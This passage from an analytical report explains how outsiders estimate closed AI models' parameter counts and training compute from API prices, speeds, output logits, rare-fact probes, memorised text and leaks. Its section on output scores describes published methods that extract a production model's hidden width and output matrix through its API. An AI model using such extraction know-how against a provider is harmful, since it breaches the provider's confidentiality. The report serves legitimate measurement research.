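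Providers get past this limit by splitting the model across several chips, so that each fetches only a share of the parameters. The chips then have to exchange results several times in every layer, and the delay grows with the number of chips. Erdil shows that at some point another chip adds more delay than it saves. In his simplified calculation, Llama 3 70B is fastest on about 26 H100s, and at that point the shortest possible time per token is approximately

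t ≈ 3 × (L × r × h)^(2/3) × (p × N / B)^(1/3)

where L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer and h the delay for one hop between chips. Larger dense models also tend to have more layers, with L growing roughly as N^(1/4). Substituting that gives a time per token proportional to the square root of N.

Measurements fit this rule well. Google researchers had reported best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for versions of the PaLM model with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Starting from the smallest model's 4 milliseconds, the rule predicts 11 and 33 for the other two. Erdil also found the rule consistent with the speeds at which the leading hosts on Nvidia hardware served Llama models of 70 and 405 billion parameters.

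Estimating size from speed requires squaring the speed, which doubles the percentage error. Erdil's baseline is Llama 3 8B at 400 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 4.5 at about 50, which is eight times slower, so the rule gives a dense model 64 times larger, or about 510 billion parameters. But Patel noted that some coding products offer a fast mode at six times the price and 2.5 times the speed. A model timed in that mode would look more than six times smaller than it would in normal mode. The provider chooses the speed, mostly through the batch size, so speed without price is weak evidence of size.

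The full version of Erdil's model therefore considers price and speed together. It accounts for long contexts, mixture-of-experts designs and the limited bandwidth between chips, then searches over numbers of chips and batch sizes for the highest speed at each cost. This gives a curve for each language model, and an analyst can check which curves pass near a closed model's price and speed. Speed alone may not distinguish two models. For example, one set of estimates puts both Llama 3.1 405B and a reported version of GPT-4's design at 61 tokens per second, but at $1.31 and $4.53 per million tokens respectively.

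The total size of a mixture-of-experts model remains difficult to estimate from its speed. Erdil puts the top speed of DeepSeek-V3 at 215 tokens per second and that of Llama 3 70B at 189, although DeepSeek-V3 has almost ten times as many parameters in total. An analyst who timed both models and assumed they were dense would conclude that DeepSeek-V3 was smaller.

### The estimate for GPT-4o

*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) applied this kind of reasoning to GPT-4o. OpenAI served the November 2024 version at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo reached at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil used an Epoch AI model to estimate how quickly and cheaply OpenAI could serve scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, at $3 per chip-hour. A model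 about an eighth the size of GPT-4 best fitted GPT-4o's speed and price, allowing for some profit. Erdil therefore estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion total parameters, but said this "could easily be off by a factor of 2". MIRI's ceiling for the same model was ten times higher.

The factor of two seems optimistic. Erdil started from a figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, which OpenAI has never published, and any error in that figure carries over to the estimate for GPT-4o. The method also assumes that GPT-4o is a smaller GPT-4 with the same proportion of active parameters. If OpenAI moved to a design with a smaller active share, GPT-4o could have more total parameters at the same price.

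Erdil's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 400 billion parameters, depends even more on the assumed profit margin. Anthropic served the model at around 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens. A very well optimized system might have broken even serving the original GPT-4 at that speed and price, so the estimate is smaller than GPT-4's size only because Erdil assumed a significant profit. He also considered that Sonnet did not slow down much with 100,000 tokens of context.

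Even a perfect estimate of size would give only N. Erdil argued that labs had started training smaller models on more tokens because smaller models were cheaper to serve, and he thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models. A small model therefore doesn't imply a small training run. Pope gave Patel an extreme example. The Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 rule for balancing model size against data, would recommend about 2 trillion training tokens for a model with 100 billion active parameters. Pope guessed that such a model might process 200 trillion tokens for users before it became obsolete, and argued that a lab would want to use similar amounts of compute for training and serving. As training token counts, these two figures give 1.2 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for the same N. Pope's inputs were guesses, but the hundredfold gap shows that much of the uncertainty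 remains even when the model's size is known.

### What else changes price and speed

Several engineering changes alter the cost of running a model without changing its parameter count. Quantisation, which stores parameters in fewer bits, reduces the number of bytes the chip has to fetch. In Erdil's simplified formula, halving p makes the fastest possible service about 26% faster. An analyst who used the square-root rule without knowing about the change would estimate a model 37% too small. The effect on price can be larger, because an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Hosts of open-weight models sometimes quantise them too. MIRI excluded the versions it knew were quantised from its lowest prices, but suspected that other hosts might be quantising models without telling customers.

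Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. The large model accepts the tokens up to the first one it rejects, and a correction step ensures that the answers have the same probabilities as if the large model had written them alone. Users therefore can't detect the technique by reading the output. If the large model accepts each token with probability a, and the small model drafts g tokens at a time, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per pass as

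V = (1 − a^g) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and g = 5, the large model produces about 3.4 tokens for each fetch of its parameters. The real gain is smaller because drafting also takes time. Erdil estimated that speculative decoding doubled the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a given cost. The square-root rule would then estimate the size of a 405-billion-parameter model at about 100 billion parameters. The best Llama 3 70B service had a better combination of price and speed than Erdil's model allowed without speculative decoding or something similar.

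New chips have a similar effect. Erdil found that each of three generations of Nvidia chips raised the speed at a given cost by around 25%, enough to make an unchanged model look about a third smaller. Closed labs also use chips designed by Google and Amazon. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, Willison noted that it was much cheaper than the previous Opus. The new model may have been smaller, but Anthropic could also have moved to newer systems with more memory per group of chips, which can run very large models much more efficiently.

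Looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times, cause an error in the opposite direction. One report claims that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way. A model that runs all its layers four times does four times the arithmetic, so its input costs as much as that of an ordinary model with four times the active parameters. An analyst would therefore overestimate the parameter count fourfold. The estimate of training compute might still be right, because the looped model also does four times the arithmetic for each training token. If it loops as often in training as in use, the inflated N is the correct one for 6 × N × D.

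The biggest remaining unknown is usually the lab's margin. Unlike most labs, DeepSeek has disclosed its serving costs, which can be used to check these estimates.

### From falling prices to an efficiency rate

Changes in price over time avoid some of these problems. If a lab's markup stays constant, it cancels out, and a fall in the price of reaching a fixed score measures how much cheaper that level of capability has become to run. To find the cost of running a whole benchmark, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) multiplied prices that Artificial Analysis listed between April 2024 and October 2025 by the number of tokens each model used, as recorded by Epoch AI. The total cost matters for reasoning models, which write long working notes before they answer and can be expensive per question even when their price per token is low.

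They then fitted

log(cost) = b0 + b1 × s + b2 × t

where s is the log-odds of the model's score and t is time in years. The coefficient b2 gives the change in cost at a constant score. A value of −1.6, for example, would mean that the cost falls by a factor of e^1.6, or about 5, each year. Gundlach and colleagues used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since those are the ones a cost-conscious customer would choose.

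For those models, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Including all models nearly halved that rate. The estimate for a test of software repairs used only 21 data points, and its uncertainty was wide enough to be consistent with no progress.

To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the fit with open-weight models only, because competition between hosts should keep their prices close to cost. They then divided the yearly fall in open-weight prices by the yearly fall in hardware prices, and estimated that better methods accounted for a factor of about 3 per year.

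The correction for competition is incomplete because hosts can also cut their margins, and MIRI's tenfold spread shows that the market was far from settled in the period the data cover. A single rate also hides large differences between levels of capability. On the science questions, the price of the highest scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation or mixture-of-experts designs may explain the faster fall at the top. Both reduce the cost of running a model but not necessarily the compute needed to train one, so the 3× rate applies only to running efficiency.

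Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell slightly faster when they included closed models in the data. Prices also dropped suddenly for models scoring between 40% and 60% on the science questions, with no similar drop among open-weight models. They attribute the drop to competition, but a secret method that made closed models cheaper to run would produce the same pattern, and we cannot tell which explanation is right from prices alone.

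## Estimating model size from a model's outputs

A lab can change a model's price and speed without changing the model, but the text a model generates and the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens depend mostly on its parameters. Researchers have tried to estimate size from these probabilities, from how many questions about obscure facts the model answers correctly, and from how well it has memorised famous texts.

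### Output scores and width

A language model carries each token through its layers as a list of d numbers, and d is the model's width. After the last layer, the model has to turn those d numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 100,000 tokens. It does this with one multiplication:

scores = W × h

Here h is the list of d numbers and W is a grid of parameters with d columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

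Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same d columns, and the input text affects only the weights. In a toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of 2, each output is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the possible outputs lie on a single plane. Any third output is then a combination of the first two, unless those two point the same way. In a real model, the first d outputs can be independent, but the next one has to be a combination of them. If an analyst stacks the outputs as rows in a grid, the grid's rank, meaning the number of independent rows, rises with each new output until it reaches d.

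The argument also works for probabilities. The logarithm of a token's probability is its score minus a number that is the same for every token in that output. Subtracting each output's average log-probability removes that number, and the resulting vectors still span at most d dimensions.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) proved this in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* and applied it to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The API returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and the researchers used the effects to work out the remaining probabilities. Because real measurements contain noise, the rank never stops rising exactly at d, so they looked at singular values, which measure how much of the data lies along each independent direction. For open models of known width, the singular values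 dropped sharply at the width. For gpt-3.5-turbo they dropped at about 4,096, and the measurement cost less than $1,000. Carlini and colleagues published a very similar method at the same time in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), and also recovered the grid W itself, up to a rotation or reflection.

### Width is not size

For a standard dense transformer, the parameter count is roughly

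N ≈ 12 × L × d²

where L is the number of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens and holds four grids of d × d parameters, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds two grids of d × 4d. That makes 4d² + 8d². For GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, the formula gives 174 billion parameters, and OpenAI's published figure is 175 billion.

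A standard transformer with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers has about 6.4 billion parameters. An outsider can measure the width from the rank of the outputs, but not the number of layers, and 64 layers would double the count. A mixture-of-experts design makes a much larger difference, because each expert is another copy of the feed-forward part. At the same width and depth, eight full-size experts per layer would bring the total to 36.5 billion parameters, and a hundred would bring it to about 430 billion. The measured width would be 4,096 for all of these models, which is why people could dispute the size of gpt-3.5-turbo even given its width.

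The outputs are better for detecting a change of model. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a model's outputs fill a d-dimensional space that is specific to its parameters and changes with even slight updates to them, so the space can serve as a signature. When a lab cuts a price, an analyst could check the signature to see whether the lab has replaced the model or is serving the old one more cheaply.

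### Measuring width after the restrictions

Finlayson and colleagues found no obvious defence that avoided both changing the model's architecture and making the API less useful. Providers seem to have accepted a less useful API. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that most commercial providers now reveal only the score of the token the model chose, and no longer let users adjust scores. The paper suggests that these restrictions may be a response to the 2024 papers.

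Their own method, NightVision, needs only these single scores and the response times. It samples next tokens under many prompts until it has scores for the same set of tokens under most of them. These scores form a complete grid, and the researchers estimate the width from it much as before. They then estimate the depth from the time the model takes to read long inputs:

T ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α

where ℓ is the length of the input, and α and β are constants fitted to models whose architecture is known. With d already estimated, the equation can be solved for L. A formula like the one above, but with a factor of about 13 for newer designs and an extra term for the vocabulary, turns the two into a parameter count. For a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, it gives about 8 billion.

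Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models. Its width estimates were off by 23% on average (9% for mixture-of-experts models). It found the exact width of 4 models and came within 10% for 12. The largest errors, 49% to 64%, were for dense models, possibly because the researchers had not collected enough scores to span all d dimensions, in which case the method gives only a lower bound.

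For models with more than three billion parameters, the error in the parameter count averaged about 53% assuming an accurate width, and about 65% when the researchers used their own estimates of width. The count depends on the square of the width, so a width estimate that is 23% too high would by itself make the count 51% too high. But the timing equation then gives a depth that is 19% too low, so the count ends up 23% too high. Below three billion parameters, the errors were often over 100%.

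The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, so applying these error rates to a leading closed model would be a large extrapolation. The timing step also shares a weakness with other estimates from speed, because its constants depend on the hardware and software that serve the model. Even among the open models, the Qwen 3.5 family needed a different line from the rest. Ellis and colleagues say they have not tested the timing estimates on mixture-of-experts models as providers actually deploy them.

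Cost is another obstacle. A typical estimate of width took about 4 × 10^11 tokens, which would cost $2 million at the $5 per million input tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.5. Where both methods work, NightVision uses 12 to 190 times as many tokens as Carlini and colleagues' method. The restrictions on scores have made estimating model size from outputs expensive and much less accurate, but not impossible.

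### Rare facts

Other methods need only the text a model produces. A model can get better at reasoning without adding parameters, but it can't deduce that Tadekho Hill is in Canada, so it has to store that fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) bases a size test on this difference. Experiments that Li cites put the storage capacity of language models at about 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, and a founding year within a 500-year span takes about 9 bits. The facts a model knows therefore set, in principle, a minimum for its size.

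That minimum is tiny, since the 1,400 facts in Li's test would fit in about 6,300 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. The test relies instead on the observation that larger models remember rarer facts, and that the share of questions they answer correctly rises steadily with the logarithm of their size.

The 1,400 questions are divided into seven tiers of 200. Examples include the capital of Norway (tier 1), the composer of the *Enigma Variations* (tier 2), the year Eliot, Maine, was founded (tier 5), and the country of Tadekho Hill (tier 7). GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. All questions in the top three tiers come from Wikidata, a public database, or from the records of computer scientists. When a question is about a scientist, the model has to name the person's subfield and one checkable detail, such as a paper or an employer.

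Six reference models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, determine the tiers. A question belongs to a reference model's tier if that model can answer it and the next model down cannot. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six answered. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro to define the sixth tier inflates its own score there, so Li leaves the Gemini 3 family out of the estimates.

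Li then tested open-weight models and fitted a line:

A = α × log10(N) + β

A is the model's average score over the seven tiers, and N is its total parameter count in billions. For a closed model, the analyst measures A and solves for N. The first version, from April 2026, used 89 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 about 5.3 trillion, and these estimates circulated widely on Twitter.

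### Scoring floors and faulty questions

Two researchers, Benjamin and Lawrence, reran Li's code for a post on the forum LessWrong and found that the 9.7 trillion estimate depended on an undocumented scoring rule. A correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. Small models tend to guess rather than refuse, so their averages on the hard tiers were negative. According to the paper, negative averages counted, but the code replaced them with zero.

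This floor raised the scores of the smallest models from about −0.39 to 0.05, but raised those of models above 500 billion parameters only from 0.51 to 0.57. This made the fitted line much flatter, so a small rise in score corresponded to a large rise in size, and the estimates for the highest-scoring closed models rose sharply. Without the floor, the fit was worse (R², the share of variation that the line explains, fell from 0.917 to 0.815), and the 90% margin of error grew from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7.

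Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 of the questions, or 9.4%, as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about researchers used names that several established researchers share. For a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, the only accepted answer was Greenland, although there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. After removing these questions and the floor, they estimated about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 1.1 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. They do not regard 1.5 trillion as GPT-5.5's likely size, but they take the gap between the two estimates as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices.

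In a revised version from about July 2026, Li credits the critique and drops the penalty, so a wrong answer scores the same as a refusal. No average can then be negative, so the floor has no effect. Li also removed 89 faulty questions and published the results under other scoring rules. The table shows some of these results for GPT-5.5, all from the revised data.

| Score for a wrong answer | R² with floor | GPT-5.5 with floor | R² without floor | GPT-5.5 without floor |
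|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (new default) | 0.910 | 4.7 trillion | 0.910 | 4.7 trillion |
| −0.5 | 0.935 | 4.6 trillion | 0.905 | 2.2 trillion |
| −1 (original penalty) | 0.934 | 4.9 trillion | 0.830 | 1.5 trillion |
| −2 | 0.920 | 4.4 trillion | 0.723 | 1.0 trillion |

The floor accounts for most of the difference between Li's estimates and those of Benjamin and Lawrence. The faulty questions seem to matter less, since Li found that removing them changed individual estimates by less than 5% under the new scoring. But the original scoring rule now gives 4.9 trillion instead of 9.7 trillion, so some other change between the versions must have halved the estimate.

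The new default gives α = 0.159 and β = 0.242. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so log10(N) = (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 ≈ 3.67, and N is about 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion. Each additional percentage point of score raises the estimate by about 16%, and five points double it. Li gives a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. When Li left out each of the 93 open-weight models in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size and 86% were within a factor of three.

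Closed models are probably harder to estimate than that test suggests. Only DeepSeek's V4-Pro and two versions of Kimi, which have about a trillion parameters each, are at the top of the calibration range, so any estimate of several trillion is an extrapolation. V4-Pro is also a weak reference point, because its score with reasoning mode off implies a size about ten times too small.

Refusals cause a larger error, which affects some labs more than others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 72.6%. On the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. On Li's line, the gap in their scores implies that Sonnet 4 is about 22 times smaller than 3.7 Sonnet, but Li attributes most of the gap to refusals. Refusals probably also explain why Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at 236 billion parameters and Opus 4.6, in the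 same mode, at about 1.3 trillion. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

Restoring the penalty would favour those models but not solve the problem. With a penalty of −1 and the floor, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion parameters to 1.2 trillion, while the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses, falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.2 trillion. Depending on the penalty, an analyst comparing OpenAI with Anthropic could conclude that GPT-4.1 is about four times the size of Opus 4.7 or that the two are the same size.

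### Memorised text

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests models on texts that nearly every large training set contains, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, rather than on obscure facts. It measures how often a model supplies the correct next word after a fragment of 4 to 24 words from one of 37 such texts. Nikolić also uses four obscure texts to measure how well each model predicts ordinary writing, and records each accuracy with and without this baseline subtracted.

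That produces 444 numbers per model. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, combines them into the single index z that best separates the models. On 19 dense open-weight models with between 8 and 405 billion parameters, Nikolić fitted

N = 41.2 × e^(0.62 × z)

with N in billions. An increase of 1 in the index thus means a model about 1.9 times larger. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size. A second test compares two models text by text to decide which is larger. Around 90% of its positive verdicts were right.

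Mixture-of-experts models don't fit the curve, so for them Nikolić claims only lower bounds. The bound is half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the target significantly outperforms, whichever is greater. It was below the true size for all 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models tested, ranging from 11% to 86% of it. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, for example, has about a trillion parameters and got a bound of 111 billion.

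These bounds are well supported but not guaranteed. The curve can overestimate the size of a mixture-of-experts model, although Nikolić argues that it shouldn't, because such a model can't memorise more than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. It gave 302 billion parameters for WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion, and the published bound of 151 billion held only because Nikolić had halved the estimate. The bounds held in all sixteen tests, but that would be fairly unsurprising even if they failed for one model in ten.

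For the closed models, the bounds are 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 217 billion for GPT-5.3 and 111 billion for each of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. Nikolić interprets the identical bounds for the last three as a sign that OpenAI stopped making its models larger and improved them through better methods and data. If so, this would be evidence of a large gain per parameter.

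The open-weight results make that reading doubtful. The three OpenAI models share a bound because they all outperformed Cohere's 111-billion-parameter Command A but not the next reference model up. Four of the open-weight mixture-of-experts models got the same bound, though their true sizes range from 397 billion to a trillion parameters. OpenAI's models could differ just as much. The same problem affects the top of the range, because the comparison can't produce a bound above 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest dense reference models.

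The table compares the two text-based methods on models covered by both. Li's figures are from the revised version. Those for GPT-4o and the two Haiku models come from putting the models' published scores into Li's formula.

| Model | Li's estimate | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 433 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 111 billion |
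| GPT-4o | 390 billion | 111 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78 billion | 35 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 billion | 49 billion |

Most of these pairs are compatible, but only because a lower bound is compatible with any higher estimate. The figures for GPT-4o are also compatible with the estimate of 200 billion from its price and speed. The exception is Claude Haiku 4.5, for which Li's figure is below Nikolić's bound, and the two methods give opposite results on whether Anthropic made its small model larger or smaller. Refusals probably explain this, because Li's test counts them as ignorance, while Nikolić's test asks for the next word of a famous text, which is unlikely to trigger refusals. Li's margin of error, a factor of 3.2, still includes 49 billion.

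Nikolić's test excludes models whose reasoning can't be switched off, such as OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini Pro, because a model that reasons first might work out the missing word. The test would also underestimate a model's size if the lab had trained it not to reproduce books, perhaps because of copyright lawsuits.

### From size to efficiency

The formula for training compute uses the active parameter count, but scores on these tests depend mainly on the total. Among the mixture-of-experts models in Li's calibration set, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence agree that the total is the better predictor, but they think the gap is exaggerated because most of the active counts were between 10 and 40 billion. In the first version, size predictions based on active parameters were only about 13% less accurate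 than those based on total parameters.

To estimate active parameters from the total, an analyst has to guess what share is active. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses about 3% of its parameters for each token, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Coder uses about 7%. If GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters in total, 144 billion would be active at the first share and 343 billion at the second. Across Li's full range for the total, the estimate runs from 46 billion to 1.1 trillion, a factor of 24. For a given number of training tokens, estimated training compute and any hidden gain calculated from it vary by the same factor.

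A lower bound on a model's size can put an upper limit on a hidden efficiency gain, because a larger model needs more compute for the same number of tokens. But if Claude Opus 4.6 has at least 433 billion parameters and 3% of them are active, the lower bound on its active parameters is only 13 billion, about a quarter of V4-Pro's count, which is too low to limit the gain much.

A looped transformer uses the same parameters several times for each token. A test of stored facts should reflect only the number of distinct parameters, so the formula would underestimate training compute by a factor of about the number of loops. An estimate based on price would overestimate the model's size, so a large mismatch between the two estimates could hint at looping, although refusals or an unusual profit margin could cause the same mismatch.

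Better training data can also distort the size estimate. Li cites research showing that the number of facts a model can store rises steeply with how often they appear in training. If a lab kept more obscure material in its training data, or repeated it more often, its model would look larger than it was. An analyst would then attribute some of the benefit of the lab's better data to model size and underestimate the hidden efficiency gain.

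Still, a knowledge score is a more stable guide to a model's size than an ordinary benchmark score, which rises as methods improve. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that knowledge scores at a given size rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a given size. Benjamin and Lawrence fitted the trend in knowledge scores in several other ways and also found it close to zero. But the upper end of Li's 95% confidence interval is 0.33 points a month, and at that rate a model two years newer than its reference models would look about three times too large.

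An analyst can therefore use tests of rare facts to find two models of similar size, then compare their scores in science or coding. If the newer model does much better, it has more capability per parameter. But the lab may have achieved this by training on many more tokens, and the analyst can't tell that from either score.

Wrong answers may also help determine whether a new release required a new pre-training run. Models that share parameters often give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, which independently trained models almost never do. Li found that GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the rare questions that both got wrong. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the share was 89%, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as a post-training update. The share was under 10% for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and for each later pair of consecutive releases up to GPT-5.4, as it would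 be if OpenAI had trained each model from scratch.

Outsiders can't confirm most of these comparisons, which rest on few questions (only nine for Opus 4 and 4.1). If they are right, they affect the compute estimate, because a lab that improves a model through post-training alone doesn't repeat the pre-training run. An analyst who assumed a new run for every release would overestimate the additional compute and underestimate how efficiently the lab used it.

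## Weighing leaks, official remarks and staff moves

Prices, speeds and model outputs give clues to a model's size but reveal very little about how many tokens the lab trained it on. A leak can supply both N and D, but it can also be wrong. Once a number has circulated for a while, it is hard to tell how many people had first-hand knowledge of it and how many were repeating it.

### Grading a leak

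An analyst can grade a leak by asking five questions.

1. How close is the source to the facts? Someone who worked on the training run is better placed than a chip supplier, who is better placed than someone repeating industry gossip.
2. How specific is the claim? "Far more efficient" can hardly turn out false. A parameter count, a layer count and a token count can, and an analyst can test whether they fit together.
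3. Can a second route check it? The route might be a price, a speed or a published graph, but it must not start from the leak itself.
4. Who gains from it? Chip companies benefit if people think models are enormous, and labs benefit if investors think they are efficient.
5. How did the lab respond? It may deny the claim, confirm it, narrow it or stay silent. A narrowing reply is often the most useful, since it puts a limit on record. Silence means little from a company that rarely comments on its models.

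Each claim in a leak should be assessed separately, because a leak can be right about a model's total size and wrong about its training data.

### GPT-4 and the 1.8 trillion parameters

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size. Three months later, in June 2023, George Hotz said that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Hotz ran a self-driving startup, so he was at best repeating what someone else had told him. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) quotes a reply from Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the AI software PyTorch, who "might have heard the same" and guessed that such information "is passed around". His reply makes the rumour more credible, but it also suggests that several people in the industry had heard it from the same few sources.

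In July, the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis published a much fuller version, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. Dylan Patel and Wong (2023) wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources". Most of the report was for paying subscribers, but the details soon leaked. According to these, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each. Each token passed through two of the experts, and OpenAI had reportedly trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens.

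These figures fit together. If GPT-4's attention parts were half the size of one expert, as they would be in a standard transformer, they held about 55 billion parameters. The total was then 16 × 111 + 55 ≈ 1,830 billion, which matches the reported 1.8 trillion. The active count was 2 × 111 + 55 ≈ 277 billion, which gives a training compute of

C ≈ 6 × (277 × 10^9) × (13 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

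or nearly 70 times GPT-3's. Anyone who knows the field could invent numbers that add up, so this is a low bar, but a garbled rumour often fails it.

Hotz's version may be garbled. In the SemiAnalysis report, each token uses two experts with 222 billion parameters between them, and somebody could have mistaken that pair for a single expert. If so, both versions come from the same facts, and their near-identical totals count as only one piece of evidence. The different expert sizes still suggest that SemiAnalysis did more than copy Hotz.

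Price and speed offer a partial check on the leaks. Patel and Wong wanted a model to write about 33 tokens per second, fast enough for the quickest readers. Eight H100s can read about 2.6 × 10^13 bytes per second from memory, so they would write only 26 tokens per second with a dense model of a trillion one-byte parameters. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older chips for $0.06 per thousand tokens, so Patel and Wong concluded that the model must use only part of its parameters for each token. But they assumed that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters, and by their own calculation eight H100s could serve a dense model of around 300 billion parameters fast enough. Their argument shows that a model of the leaked size had to be a mixture of experts, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was that size.

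Outsiders' March 2023 estimate from OpenAI's graph is a better second source because it came before the leak. Assuming a mixture-of-experts design, it put the base model at around 1.1 trillion parameters, which is the right order of magnitude. But it estimated about 2 trillion training tokens, while the leak reported 13 trillion.

### Is Nvidia a second source?

The evidence people cite most often for the leak came from Nvidia. At the company's annual conference in March 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI's state-of-the-art model, which he did not name, had about 1.8 trillion parameters. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2024) reported this as a statement about GPT-4. Nvidia's *Demystifying AI Inference Deployments for Trillion Parameter Large Language Models* uses a "GPT MoE 1.8T" model with 16 experts as its worked example, but does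 not say that the model is GPT-4. Jim Fan, a research manager at Nvidia, did name GPT-4, writing on X that "GPT-4-1.8T" could finish training in 90 days on 2,000 of the company's new Blackwell chips.

Nvidia supplies OpenAI's hardware, so it would be well placed to know, and Huang would probably have avoided a figure that he knew was badly wrong. But both matching details, the total and the 16 experts, had been public since July 2023. Nvidia needed a realistic large model to show off its chips, and the SemiAnalysis figures were an obvious choice for anyone in the chip industry. If Nvidia wanted to protect a customer's secrets, it also had a reason to prefer a number from the press. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) points out that Fan was OpenAI's first intern, but an internship in the company's early days is no evidence of inside knowledge about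 GPT-4.

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on independence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of Nvidia's figures if the leak is true / chance of them if it is false)

Suppose an analyst was 70% confident in the leak before the conference (odds of 7 to 3), and that there was a 90% chance of Nvidia using these figures if the leak was true. If Nvidia had its own information, the chance of it landing on the same figures when the leak was false might be 10%. The ratio of these two chances is 9, which raises the analyst's confidence to about 95%. If Nvidia took the figures from the press, it would have been equally likely to use them whether or not they were true, so the ratio is 1 and the confidence stays at 70%. A ratio of 2, which allows for Huang's likely reluctance to show a number he knew was wrong, gives 82%. The lower end of this range seems right, because Nvidia added no detail about the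 model's design that wasn't already public. The three mentions should also count as one, since they all come from the same company.

Huang put the training time on a single chip at a thousand years, and in the speech he assumed the chip does 10^15 operations per second. That comes to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1.5 times the leaked figure. The agreement could be a coincidence, though. He described the training data as "several trillion tokens", and for 3 trillion tokens the formula also gives 3.2 × 10^25 if one multiplies by the total parameters instead of the active ones.

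OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the leak by March 2024, according to Windows Report. Huang had a motive to overstate the model's size, because he was making the case for bigger chips, while SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions and would lose customers if its figures turned out to be invented. The total of about 1.8 trillion parameters is probably right, and 16 experts are more likely than eight. SemiAnalysis is the only source for the figure of 13 trillion tokens, which matters just as much to the compute estimate.

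### GPT-6 Astra and recurrent depth

About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) claimed, based on inside information, that the model uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X within days. His post was mainly about whether outsiders should worry that the design makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor, but he also wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4".

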